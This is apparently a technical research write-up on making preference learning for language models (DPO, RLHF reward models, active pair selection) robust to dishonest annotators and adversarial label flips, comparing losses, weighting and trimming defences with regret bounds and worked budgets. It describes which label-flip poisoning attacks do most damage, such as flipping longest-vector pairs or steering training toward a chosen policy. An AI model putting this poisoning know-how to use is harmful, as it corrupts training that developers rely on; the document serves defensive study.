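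The test used 3,000 images of airplanes and frogs, with 11 labellers. Honest labellers made mistakes 5% of the time, and one malicious labeller called airplanes frogs. The method reached 89% accuracy with about a third of the images. Random selection without checks stayed between 44% and 52%, even with all 3,000. With no attacker, the method needed 572 labels on average to reach 89%, compared with 1,186 for random selection.

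The comparison doesn't show how much the checks contributed, because the method also chose more varied images and trained on artificial ones. The baseline's collapse is also surprising. If the 11 labellers had shared the images equally, only about 9% of airplanes would have had malicious labels, which shouldn't reduce a two-class model to guessing. Lin, Luley and Xiong don't say how they assigned the images.

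The relabelling step would work badly on close preferences. If people split 55–45 on a pair, three honest annotators would disagree 74% of the time, so the learner would discard most such pairs. When all three did agree, they would choose the minority view 35% of the time, which could lower the learner's confidence in an honest annotator. Lies about a topic missing from the trusted set would also fail to trigger relabelling, because they would not lower the measured accuracy.

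Other methods model workers' intent directly. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes one that estimates each worker's skill, each task's difficulty and whether each worker is honest or adversarial. The method protected the combined answer and identified adversarial workers, whom the developer could then block.

All voting methods have trouble when most annotators are malicious. If 60% are malicious and the honest ones agree, a single label is wrong 60% of the time and a three-person vote is wrong 65% of the time. But in *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) report that even when only a third of annotators were genuine, their active learner matched one that always received correct labels. It also beat majority voting and GLAD, a standard method that estimates annotator ability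 and item difficulty, including when every annotator was either weak or malicious.

Votes alone can't show which of two groups of annotators is honest, because reversing every answer and swapping the groups would produce equally plausible data. The learner needs other evidence. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi model the data together with the labellers, and a preference learner could start from a small set of comparisons labelled by people the developer trusts.

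## Can the training rule limit what one label does?

A developer who can't find the false labels can still change how training uses every label. Under the logistic loss, flipping a label shifts the gradient by $v$, the feature difference between the honest winner and loser, regardless of the predicted gap. Other losses produce a different shift, and some training rules give certain comparisons less weight or drop them. An active learner may have chosen those same comparisons because it expected to learn the most from their labels.

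### Corrections designed for random errors

Write $u=\theta^\top v$ for the predicted gap in the honest winner's favour and $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$ for the logistic loss, so that a flip adds $\ell(-u)-\ell(u)=u$.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses label smoothing. If the developer assumes that a share $e$ of labels is wrong, it trains on a mixture of each label and its reverse:

$$(1-e)\,\ell(u)+e\,\ell(-u).$$

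A flip swaps $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(-u)$, so it adds $(1-e)u-eu=(1-2e)u$ to the loss and shifts the gradient by $(1-2e)v$.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO, which subtracts the reversed label instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(u)-e\,\ell(-u)}{1-2e}.$$

If labels flip at random with probability $e$, the average of the rDPO loss over those flips equals the logistic loss on clean labels. Flipping one label adds $\big((1-e)u+eu\big)/(1-2e)$ to the rDPO loss, so the gradient shifts by $v/(1-2e)$. With $e=0.1$, a flip shifts the gradient by $v$ under the logistic loss, $0.8v$ under cDPO and $1.25v$ under rDPO. With $e=0.3$, the shift is $0.4v$ under cDPO and $2.5v$ under rDPO.

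rDPO enlarges flips because it has to undo the shrinkage that random errors cause. *ROPO* (2024) shows that if a share $\eta$ of labels flips at random, DPO learns the probability $P+(1-2P)\eta$ instead of the true $P$. With 10% random flips, a 90% preference looks like 82%. rDPO stretches an observed share $f$ to $(f-e)/(1-2e)$, which turns 82% back into 90%. It stretches the effect of every label equally, including the false ones.

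Suppose 70 of 100 labels on one pair favour response A. With $e=0.1$, the fitted chance that A wins is 70% under the logistic loss, 66% under cDPO and 75% under rDPO. Flipping one of those 70 labels lowers these figures by 1, 0.8 and 1.25 percentage points. But cDPO weakens honest labels as much as false ones, and all three losses tie the responses at 50 labels each, so reversing the ranking takes the same number of flips under each loss.

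If an attacker concentrates 30 flips on this pair, only 40 labels favour A. The fitted probability that A is preferred is then 40% under the logistic loss, 42% under cDPO and 37.5% under rDPO, so rDPO favours the wrong answer most strongly.

*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO produced better language models than DPO and cDPO when preferences were noisy. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai compared random label flips with deliberately chosen ones. They trained linear DPO models on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with 30% of labels flipped, and gave rDPO the correct flip rate. They measured the KL divergence between each policy and one trained by DPO on clean labels, which is zero if the two policies are identical.

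Correcting for how many labels are false doesn't make rDPO safe if an attacker chooses which ones. With random flips, rDPO's divergence was 0.010, compared with 0.041 for DPO. But rDPO did worse than DPO when the attacker flipped the pairs with the longest difference vectors, at 0.304 compared with 0.155. It also did worse against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy, at 1.079 compared with 0.289.

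### Losses that discount confident contradictions

The sigmoid loss, $1-\sigma(u)$, can never exceed 1. An honest label contributes the gradient $-\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)v$ and a false one $+\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)v$, so a flip shifts the gradient by

$$2\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,v.$$

This is $0.5v$ at a tie and about $0.09v$ at a gap of 3. Flipping the label on a clear pair therefore has little effect once the model has learned the right answer.

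There is also an intermediate option. Luo and colleagues point out that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on the exact negative log-likelihood under a known flip rate,

$$-\log\big[(1-e)\sigma(u)+e\,\sigma(-u)\big].$$

This loss never exceeds $-\log e$. The table shows how far one flip shifts the gradient, as a multiple of the length of $v$, with $e=0.1$ for the losses that use it.

| Loss | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 5 |
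|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unbiased correction (rDPO) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Exact likelihood, known flip rate | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

For the last two losses, the usual claim about close comparisons is correct. Suppose a dishonest annotator flips 50 labels and all the difference vectors have the same length. Under smallest-margin selection, nearly all the flips are on near-ties, and with the sigmoid loss their shifts add up to 25 units. If random selection split the flips evenly between ties and pairs with a gap of 3, the total would be about 15. Active selection therefore makes the total shift about 1.7 times as large, whereas with the logistic loss the total would be the same under either selection method.

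The difference is larger in a fitted model. The next table shows how far flipping one vote moves the estimated gap, again with 100 votes on a single pair. A penalty of $\tfrac12u^2$ keeps the estimates finite.

| Votes before and after the flip | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 51–49 to 50–50 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 95–5 to 94–6 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Like a majority vote, the sigmoid loss magnifies small shifts when the count is close.

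Bounded losses can also make early false labels harder to correct. Suppose false labels have taught the model a gap of 3 in the wrong direction. An honest label that contradicts this has a weight of 0.95 under the logistic loss but only 0.045 under the sigmoid loss, so it takes about 21 honest labels under the sigmoid loss to equal the weight of one under the logistic loss.

Dr. DPO, an existing method that Yang, Xu and Lai also tested, did much worse than DPO. It maximises the logarithm of the average of $\exp(-\ell(u)/\beta')$. They set $\beta'=1$, which makes each term $\sigma(u)$, so the method is equivalent to minimising the average sigmoid loss. Its divergence was twice DPO's with random flips (0.082), nearly three times DPO's when the attacker flipped the longest vectors (0.423), and nearly four times DPO's under the targeted attack (1.066). With 30% of labels false, the model may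 have fitted enough of them that honest labels looked like the outliers.

More recent methods use other bounded losses. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) presents Hölder-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence behind DPO's objective with a divergence less sensitive to contamination. The paper proves that a false label's influence falls towards zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly, and shows that DPO lacks this property. Hölder-DPO also uses these contradictions to identify likely false labels. Like the sigmoid loss, it has little basis for distinguishing false labels from true ones when the model predicts a near-tie.

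*DPO-PRO* trains against plausible errors in the preference probabilities, which is equivalent to adding a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. It improved robustness to noisy preferences on standard benchmarks and on a public-health task. The penalty could keep a few false votes on a close pair from creating a large reward gap. However, the method needs some evidence that the preference is weak, and a single label per pair doesn't provide it.

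### Limiting each label by its uncertainty

Di and colleagues keep the logistic loss but give uncertain comparisons less weight. Their learner measures the uncertainty of a comparison with feature difference $z$ as

$$U(z)=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_i w_i\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of an earlier label, $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope the preference curve $\sigma$ can have on any permitted pair. $U$ is roughly the square root of the leverage. In each round, the learner does the following:

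1. Fit the reward parameters to all the earlier labels, using their weights.
2. Choose the two responses with the highest sum of predicted rewards plus a bonus proportional to $U(z)$.
3. Receive the label, which the strong adversary may have flipped.
4. Give the label the weight $w=\min\{1,\alpha/U(z)\}$.

The product $wU(z)$ can't exceed $\alpha$, so $C$ flips can widen the learner's margin of error by at most $\alpha C$. Di and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt d/(C\sqrt\kappa)$, where $d$ is the number of features. This limits the widening to $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, about the same size as the error from ordinary sampling.

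They measure performance by regret. Each round's regret is twice the reward of the best response minus the rewards of the two chosen responses. Over $T$ rounds, the total is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do better for preference curves in general.

With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, the two terms are equal at 100 flips. With fewer flips, the bound is at most twice what it would be with none. But a dishonest annotator who answers 5% of the questions can make 500 flips. Since $\kappa$ is at most 0.25 for the logistic curve, the second term then allows a regret of at least 4 per round, before constants. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a learner can't lose more than that even without the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore useful against a small fixed number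 of flips, but not against a fixed share of the labels.

The developer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $C$. Di and colleagues suggest assuming a limit, such as $\sqrt T$ flips. The guarantee holds only if the true number doesn't exceed that limit. They cite an earlier proof that a learner can't have nearly the best possible regret on clean labels and also withstand far more than about $\sqrt T$ flips by a strong adversary.

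For the logistic curve, $\kappa$ is the slope at the widest permitted gap. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the widest gap is 2 and $1/\kappa$ is about 10. Doubling the range of rewards raises $1/\kappa$ to about 57. A second version of the algorithm estimates the slope separately for each pair, which removes $1/\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term but not from the term for flips.

Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary can reserve its flips for the most lopsided pairs, where the slope is close to $\kappa$. That part of the worst-case guarantee therefore depends on flips far from a tie. The lower bound doesn't settle whether this dependence is unavoidable for the logistic curve, because its proof uses a curve whose slope is constant near a tie.

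In simulations with 5 features, 32 possible responses and 2,000 rounds, an attacker made 45 flips. Di and colleagues tested four attacks:

- flip the first 45 labels;
- flip labels at random;
- flip only labels that agree with the true preference;
- make one inferior response win every comparison until the flips run out.

The weighted learner had the lowest regret under all four. One of its competitors used the same selection rule without the weights, so the weights probably explain much of the difference. Attacks that flipped only correct labels caused much more regret than attacks that flipped labels regardless of whether they were correct.

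### Online RLHF with corrupted labels

An online RLHF system collects comparisons while its policy is still changing. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a learner in this setting can lose more reward than necessary if it treats all feedback as equally reliable.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the same kind of weight to sequences of actions. After each episode, an annotator compares what the learner did with a fixed reference. The learner sets the label's weight before the label arrives, so the attacker can't change that weight by corrupting the label.

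Their learner tries to improve its average reward over the worst share $a$ of outcomes. This focus makes false labels more harmful. The error term for flipped labels grows with $1/a$, while the leading term for ordinary sampling error grows only with $1/\sqrt a$. When $a$ is 20%, the term for flipped labels is about 5 times as large as it is for average reward, and the sampling term is about 2.2 times as large.

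Ni and Lai tested a small two-step problem with 6,000 episodes and 20 flips. Under four attacks, the weighted learner's regret averaged about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a learner that allowed for the same number of flips but weighted all labels equally. When both learners also had to learn how actions affected outcomes, the averages were about 3,600 and 6,000.

A third learner, which did not account for attacks, could lose less reward than the robust learners over the same period because its narrower margin of error led to less cautious exploration. But with 80 flips, the true reward parameters fell outside that margin at some point in every trial. Weighting reduces how much reward a learner gives up for a guarantee, but a system facing a weak attack may still lose less reward without one.

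### Removing the pairs where a flip shifts the gradient most

Yang, Xu and Lai proposed two defences for a finished dataset. Before training starts, both use the constant gradient shift to calculate how much effect flipping each pair's label could have. Each pair's score is $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, which is the same whether or not someone flipped the label.

Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but weights the pair ranked $r$ by $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. As $\tau$ increases, the method goes from almost removing these pairs to almost matching ordinary DPO.

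Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $\delta$ the highest score that remains after trimming. The main theorem states that, for any attack with at most $K$ flips, the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the clean gradient on all the data by at most

$$b+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The first term, $b$, is the error from discarding honest information. The second is the effect of flips on the remaining pairs. Soft-Trim-K has a similar bound, with weighted scores.

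Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.5. Fifty flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.10 without a defence and by up to 0.026 after trimming, so trimming improves the guarantee if $b$ is below 0.074. However, the paper's general formula only guarantees that $b$ is at most 0.125. A limit based on that formula alone is never smaller than the limit for undefended DPO. Trimming provably helps only if the developer has other reasons to think that the discarded pairs resemble the ones kept.

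The table gives results for the SHP test with 30% of labels flipped. "With penalty" means that training also penalised movement away from the starting parameters. The figures are again divergences from the policy trained on clean labels.

| Method | Random flips | Longest vectors flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
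| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K worked best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removed. The targeted attack chose flips for their direction as well as their length, and only 42% of them were among the removed pairs. Against this attack, trimming alone did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement came from adding the penalty to plain DPO, and trimming added a little more. Two methods designed for shifts in the data did better still, with divergences of 0.103 and 0.107, but they also moved the policy by about 0.09 when every label was correct.

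The team repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from SHP, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) and UltraFeedback-Binarized. These tests used only two candidate responses per prompt, so their results aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
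| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, a more realistic share for a dishonest annotator, none of the defences in the table beat ordinary DPO, and the penalty at least doubled the divergence. With 30% flipped, the penalty helped on all three datasets, while trimming alone made results worse. The attacks were not adapted to the defence, so an attacker who knew about the trimming might do more damage.

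$K$ is also difficult to choose. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, raising the assumed share of flipped labels from 0% to 32% increased Trim-K's divergence on every dataset unless training also used the penalty. If $K$ is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Discounting labels the learner paid for

The conflict with active selection occurs within the algorithm of Di and colleagues, which gives a bonus to comparisons with high uncertainty and then reduces the weight of their labels because of that uncertainty.

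In the earlier example of politeness and citations, the entries in $H$ are 25 and 1, so the uncertainties are 0.2 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, a politeness label keeps its full weight and a new citation label gets a weight of 0.2. The citation label then has a fifth of its usual effect, whether it is honest or flipped. At full weight, twelve labels on near-ties would raise the citation entry from 1 to 4, but with these weights it takes about 40.

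Weighting still helps against an attacker who can flip only a fixed number of labels, because the extra honest labels dilute the flipped ones. It does little against an attacker who answers a fixed share of the questions.

The weights can change which questions are worth asking. If two comparisons both have reduced weights, the value of each grows only with the square root of its leverage. A comparison with a predicted gap of 2 then needs about 5.7 times the leverage of an exact tie to be equally informative, compared with 2.4 times at full weight. A learner that accounts for its own weights will therefore ask about more near-ties.

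Trimming conflicts with active selection in another way. It scores each pair by the length of its difference vector, regardless of what earlier labels have covered. The politeness and citation pairs therefore get the same score, although flipping a label has a much larger effect on a citation pair. And if an acquisition rule has already collected mostly long vectors, removing the longest 5% discards 50 of 1,000 purchased labels but hardly lowers $\delta$, so the developer gains almost no protection.

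Bounded losses especially undermine APL, because the sigmoid loss almost removes the large corrections that APL is designed to select. *ROPO* raises a similar problem by giving less weight to labels that appear uncertain based on the model's predicted gap.

A developer could use uncertainty to decide which labels need confirming, and restore a label's full weight once a second annotator agrees. In the citation example, paying for two labels with a weight of 0.2 adds about 0.10 to the entry in $H$. Paying for one label and its confirmation adds 0.25, because the confirmed label has full weight. The proof by Di and colleagues doesn't cover this scheme, because it requires the learner to set each weight before seeing the label.

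## What does robustness cost in labels?

Extra votes, random queries and reduced weights all use up some of the labels that active selection saves. Whether these defenses are worth using depends on how many labels active selection saves and how much more damage an attacker can do to a smaller dataset.

### When a smaller dataset helps the attacker

Suppose random selection needs 60,000 labels to reach a given accuracy and active selection needs 10,000. The table shows the share of labels each attacker would then control.

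| Attacker | 60,000 random labels | 10,000 active labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder who flips 300 labels | 0.5% | 3% |
| Annotator who answers 500 questions | 0.8% | 5% |
| Annotators who answer 5% of the questions | 5% | 5% |

As before, the smaller dataset helps an intruder who can flip a fixed number of labels, because those flips make up a share of the data six times larger. It doesn't help a malicious annotator who answers a fixed share of the questions. Bringing the intruder's share back down to 0.5% would take 60,000 labels, which would undo the reduction in labels.

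However, the share of dishonest annotators is less predictable in a small team. If each annotator gives 500 labels and has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the larger dataset needs 120 people and the smaller one needs 20. The chance that at least 15% of the team is dishonest is below 0.01% with 120 people and about 7.5% with 20. A developer can avoid this added risk by keeping the large team and asking each person for fewer labels.

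The saving can also leave some comparisons much less protected than others. Zhao and Jun analyse a case in which every comparison tests its own feature and the learner has to predict every winner. Suppose there are 20 comparisons, one with a reward gap of 0.1 and the rest with a gap of 1. A leverage-based rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it might give each of the 20 comparisons the 1,000 labels that the close one needs. Their remaining-uncertainty rule would collect only about 10 labels for each clear comparison, so it would need about 1,190 labels in total instead of 20,000.

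| Comparison | Flips to reverse it, even spread | Flips to reverse it, remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Close (gap of 0.1) | About 25 | About 25 |
| Clear (gap of 1) | About 231 | About 3 |

The learner collects as many labels as before on the close comparison, so that comparison is exactly as hard to reverse. It collects fewer labels on the clear comparisons, which therefore become easy to attack.

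### How large is the saving today?

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Using a language model with 9 billion parameters, their learner needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that their learner with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. They put the gains in earlier work at 2 to 5 times.

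Choosing better questions explains only part of this result, because the new learner also updated its reward model and language model after every 64 labels, while the offline baseline collected all its responses from the starting model. A larger reward model both simulated the annotators and judged the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in labels would remain with real people, whether honest or dishonest.

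Melikidze and colleagues isolated the effect of pair choice better by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only which two of the 30 models' responses a language-model judge compared. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The table gives the improvement over that starting model in points out of 100. The DPO column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The last column is accuracy on a reward-model benchmark.

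| How the pair was chosen | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random responses against another of the four | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst, after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
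| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise. Among the active rules, the two that favour pairs with wide gaps between responses did best on both measures. The other three did worse than random selection for DPO, and two of them also did worse for reward modelling. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses but often paired two strong ones, which left little difference to learn from.

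The general-preference benchmark accounts for much of the DPO gain. Without it, the average improvement is 3.6 points for random selection, 8.3 for DRTS and 6.7 for DeltaUCB, so the wide-gap rules still lead.

How much active selection reduces the number of labels needed depends heavily on what the developer trains. For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 chosen at random, a 6- to 12-fold reduction. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected labels to match the full dataset without active selection, only a 1.5-fold reduction. The intruder's 300 flips would therefore make up 3% to 6% of the labels for DPO and 0.75% for a reward model.

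### Why another experiment found no saving

Oh and colleagues compared APL with random selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidates. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, several judges and three runs per setting. APL gave no consistent advantage. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained with random selection beat its starting point in 54.7% of comparisons, and the model trained with APL did so in 49.0%. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random selection led by 3 to 19 points for all three models tested.

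APL also took about 20 times as long as random selection for each cycle of querying and updating (181 seconds versus 9). If processor time costs $3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle. That is hard to justify when a cheap model supplies the labels, but trivial if it means a doctor has to provide even one fewer label.

APL seemed to prevent some failures in Gemma-2B, the model most prone to them. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while APL left it almost unchanged. The random runs varied so much that a few collapsed runs probably account for the drop. APL didn't protect every model, however. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on general instructions, it lost 9.4 points under APL and gained 1.1 under random selection with the same judge.

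Both groups tested rules that seek wide gaps, so that preference alone can't explain why their results differ. Their experiments differed in at least four other ways:

- **Rules.** APL judges the gap with the model it is training and skips some prompts, while DRTS and DeltaUCB use a separate ensemble and cover every prompt.
- **Candidate pools.** Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different ability. Oh and colleagues drew all the candidates for a prompt from one small model, where a wide predicted gap is more likely to be a mistake by the model than a real difference in quality.
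- **Judges.** Melikidze and colleagues used one large language model that scored four aspects of each response. Oh and colleagues deliberately included a weak reward model that training could exploit.
- **Measures.** Melikidze and colleagues reported benchmark scores. Oh and colleagues also reported win rates, which can be misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty replies while its win rate rose above 70%.

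The candidate pool is the most likely main cause. The rules that paired two similar responses did badly even in Melikidze and colleagues' pool, and a single small model may produce few dissimilar pairs. Running APL on the 30-model pool and DeltaUCB on the small model's own responses would test this.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

He, Zhou and colleagues proved the limit on unknown flip budgets that Di and colleagues cite (*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, 2022). Their learner picks one option per round and receives a numerical reward. If its regret on clean data is nearly the best possible, a strong adversary whose budget it doesn't know can make it lose a constant amount per round, using total corruption of about the square root of the number of rounds.

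The proof compares two cases. In the first, option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and every other option gives 1/8. An efficient learner soon stops trying the others, so it rarely picks at least one of them, say option 2. In the second case, option 2 gives 3/8 and is the best choice, but the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8 whenever the learner picks it. The learner sees exactly what it saw in the first case, so it abandons option 2 and loses at least 1/8 in almost every later round.

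Suppose there are 21 options and a million rounds, and the learner guarantees a regret of at most 21,000 without corruption. The adversary needs to corrupt at most 16,800 picks, by 1/4 each, for a total of 4,200. With probability at least one half, the learner then loses about 123,000. The attack needs little corruption because an efficient learner rarely picks option 2, and the adversary only has to corrupt those picks.

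The argument should also apply to comparisons. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons, an adversary who flips a third of those wins makes it appear to win 40%.

A learner can tolerate more flipped labels if it accepts a weaker guarantee on clean data. Over 10,000 rounds, a nearly optimal learner can tolerate about 100 flips. Tolerating 500 would make its guarantee on clean data about five times as weak. No learner can both withstand a strong adversary who corrupts a fixed share of all rounds and have its average loss on clean data shrink towards zero.

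Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) had already shown, in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, that their algorithm's extra regret grows with the budget $C$ if the budget is known and with $C^2$ if it isn't. Over 10,000 rounds, $C^2$ equals the number of rounds at 100 flips, which is the same threshold.

The limit assumes that the attacker acts after the learner chooses. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that learners can achieve lower regret against an adversary who must act first. He et al. note that, against such an adversary, a learner can handle an unknown budget about as well as a known one. A dishonest annotator who receives a random 5% of the questions is much weaker than the attacker the proof requires, because honest people would answer the other 95% of questions about option 2. The result also concerns reward lost during learning, so it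 doesn't establish how many labels a reward model needs.

### Three ways to spend 10,000 labels

A worked budget shows how the size of the saving and the strength of the attack interact. The three plans are plain active selection, random selection, and a guarded plan that picks 20% of its pairs at random, the rest actively, and collects three votes on every high-influence pair. The numbers are invented, with these assumptions:

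- Every label costs the same, computing is free, and honest people agree on every pair.
- An actively chosen pair teaches as much as $s$ random pairs.
- With no attack, 10,000 random pairs leave 4 points of avoidable error, which falls with the square root of the number of random pairs the data are worth.
- Under every plan a tenth of the pairs have high influence, and the developer can identify them. A wrong answer does 10 units of harm on those pairs and 1 unit on the others.
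- Each unit of harm per 100 pairs adds half a point of error. Harm on actively chosen pairs counts $A$ times as much, where $A$ is the amplification ratio with the number of labels and flips held equal.
- The attackers are dishonest annotators who answer a random 5% of the questions and always lie, or a strong adversary with 100 flips.

The guarded plan covers 8,333 pairs. At $s=6$, these are equivalent to about 41,700 random pairs, compared with 60,000 for plain active selection. The table gives the total avoidable error in points, with the lowest value in bold.

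| $s$ | $A$ | Attack | Plain active | Guarded | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | None | **1.6** | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 5% of annotators | 6.4 | **4.6** | 8.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 100 flips | 6.6 | **5.0** | 9.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5% of annotators | 11.1 | **6.7** | 8.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 flips | 11.6 | **8.0** | 9.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | None | **3.3** | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 5% of annotators | 12.8 | **8.4** | 8.8 |
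| 1.5 | 2 | 100 flips | 13.3 | 9.7 | **9.0** |

Plain active selection performs best when nobody attacks. With $s=6$ and $A=1$, the guarded plan does 0.3 points worse than plain active selection without an attack, but does at least as well once dishonest annotators supply about 0.7% of the labels or a strong adversary flips 17 labels. Random selection beats plain active selection under either attack once $A$ exceeds about 1.5 at $s=6$, or about 1.15 at $s=1.5$.

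The random queries help when early false labels make the learner stop asking about a topic. If the topic covers 2% of the pool, as in the earlier medical example, getting all of it wrong adds 2 percentage points to the plain active learner's error. The guarded plan would draw about 33 random queries on that topic, probably enough to outweigh the false labels.

The triple votes provide most of the protection against the two attacks in the table, and random selection can use them too. Random selection with three votes on its high-influence pairs would have an error of 7.0 points against the dishonest annotators and 7.4 against the 100 flips. At $A=2$, it would beat the guarded plan against the flips even if $s=6$, and against both attacks if $s=1.5$.

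All three plans spend the whole budget. A developer who wanted to save money instead could buy 1,667 active labels at $s=6$ and expect the same clean error as from 10,000 random ones. With $A=1$, the dishonest annotators would still add 4.75 points, as they would under random selection. But the 100 flips would be 6% of the labels, and by the same arithmetic they would add 30 points instead of 5.
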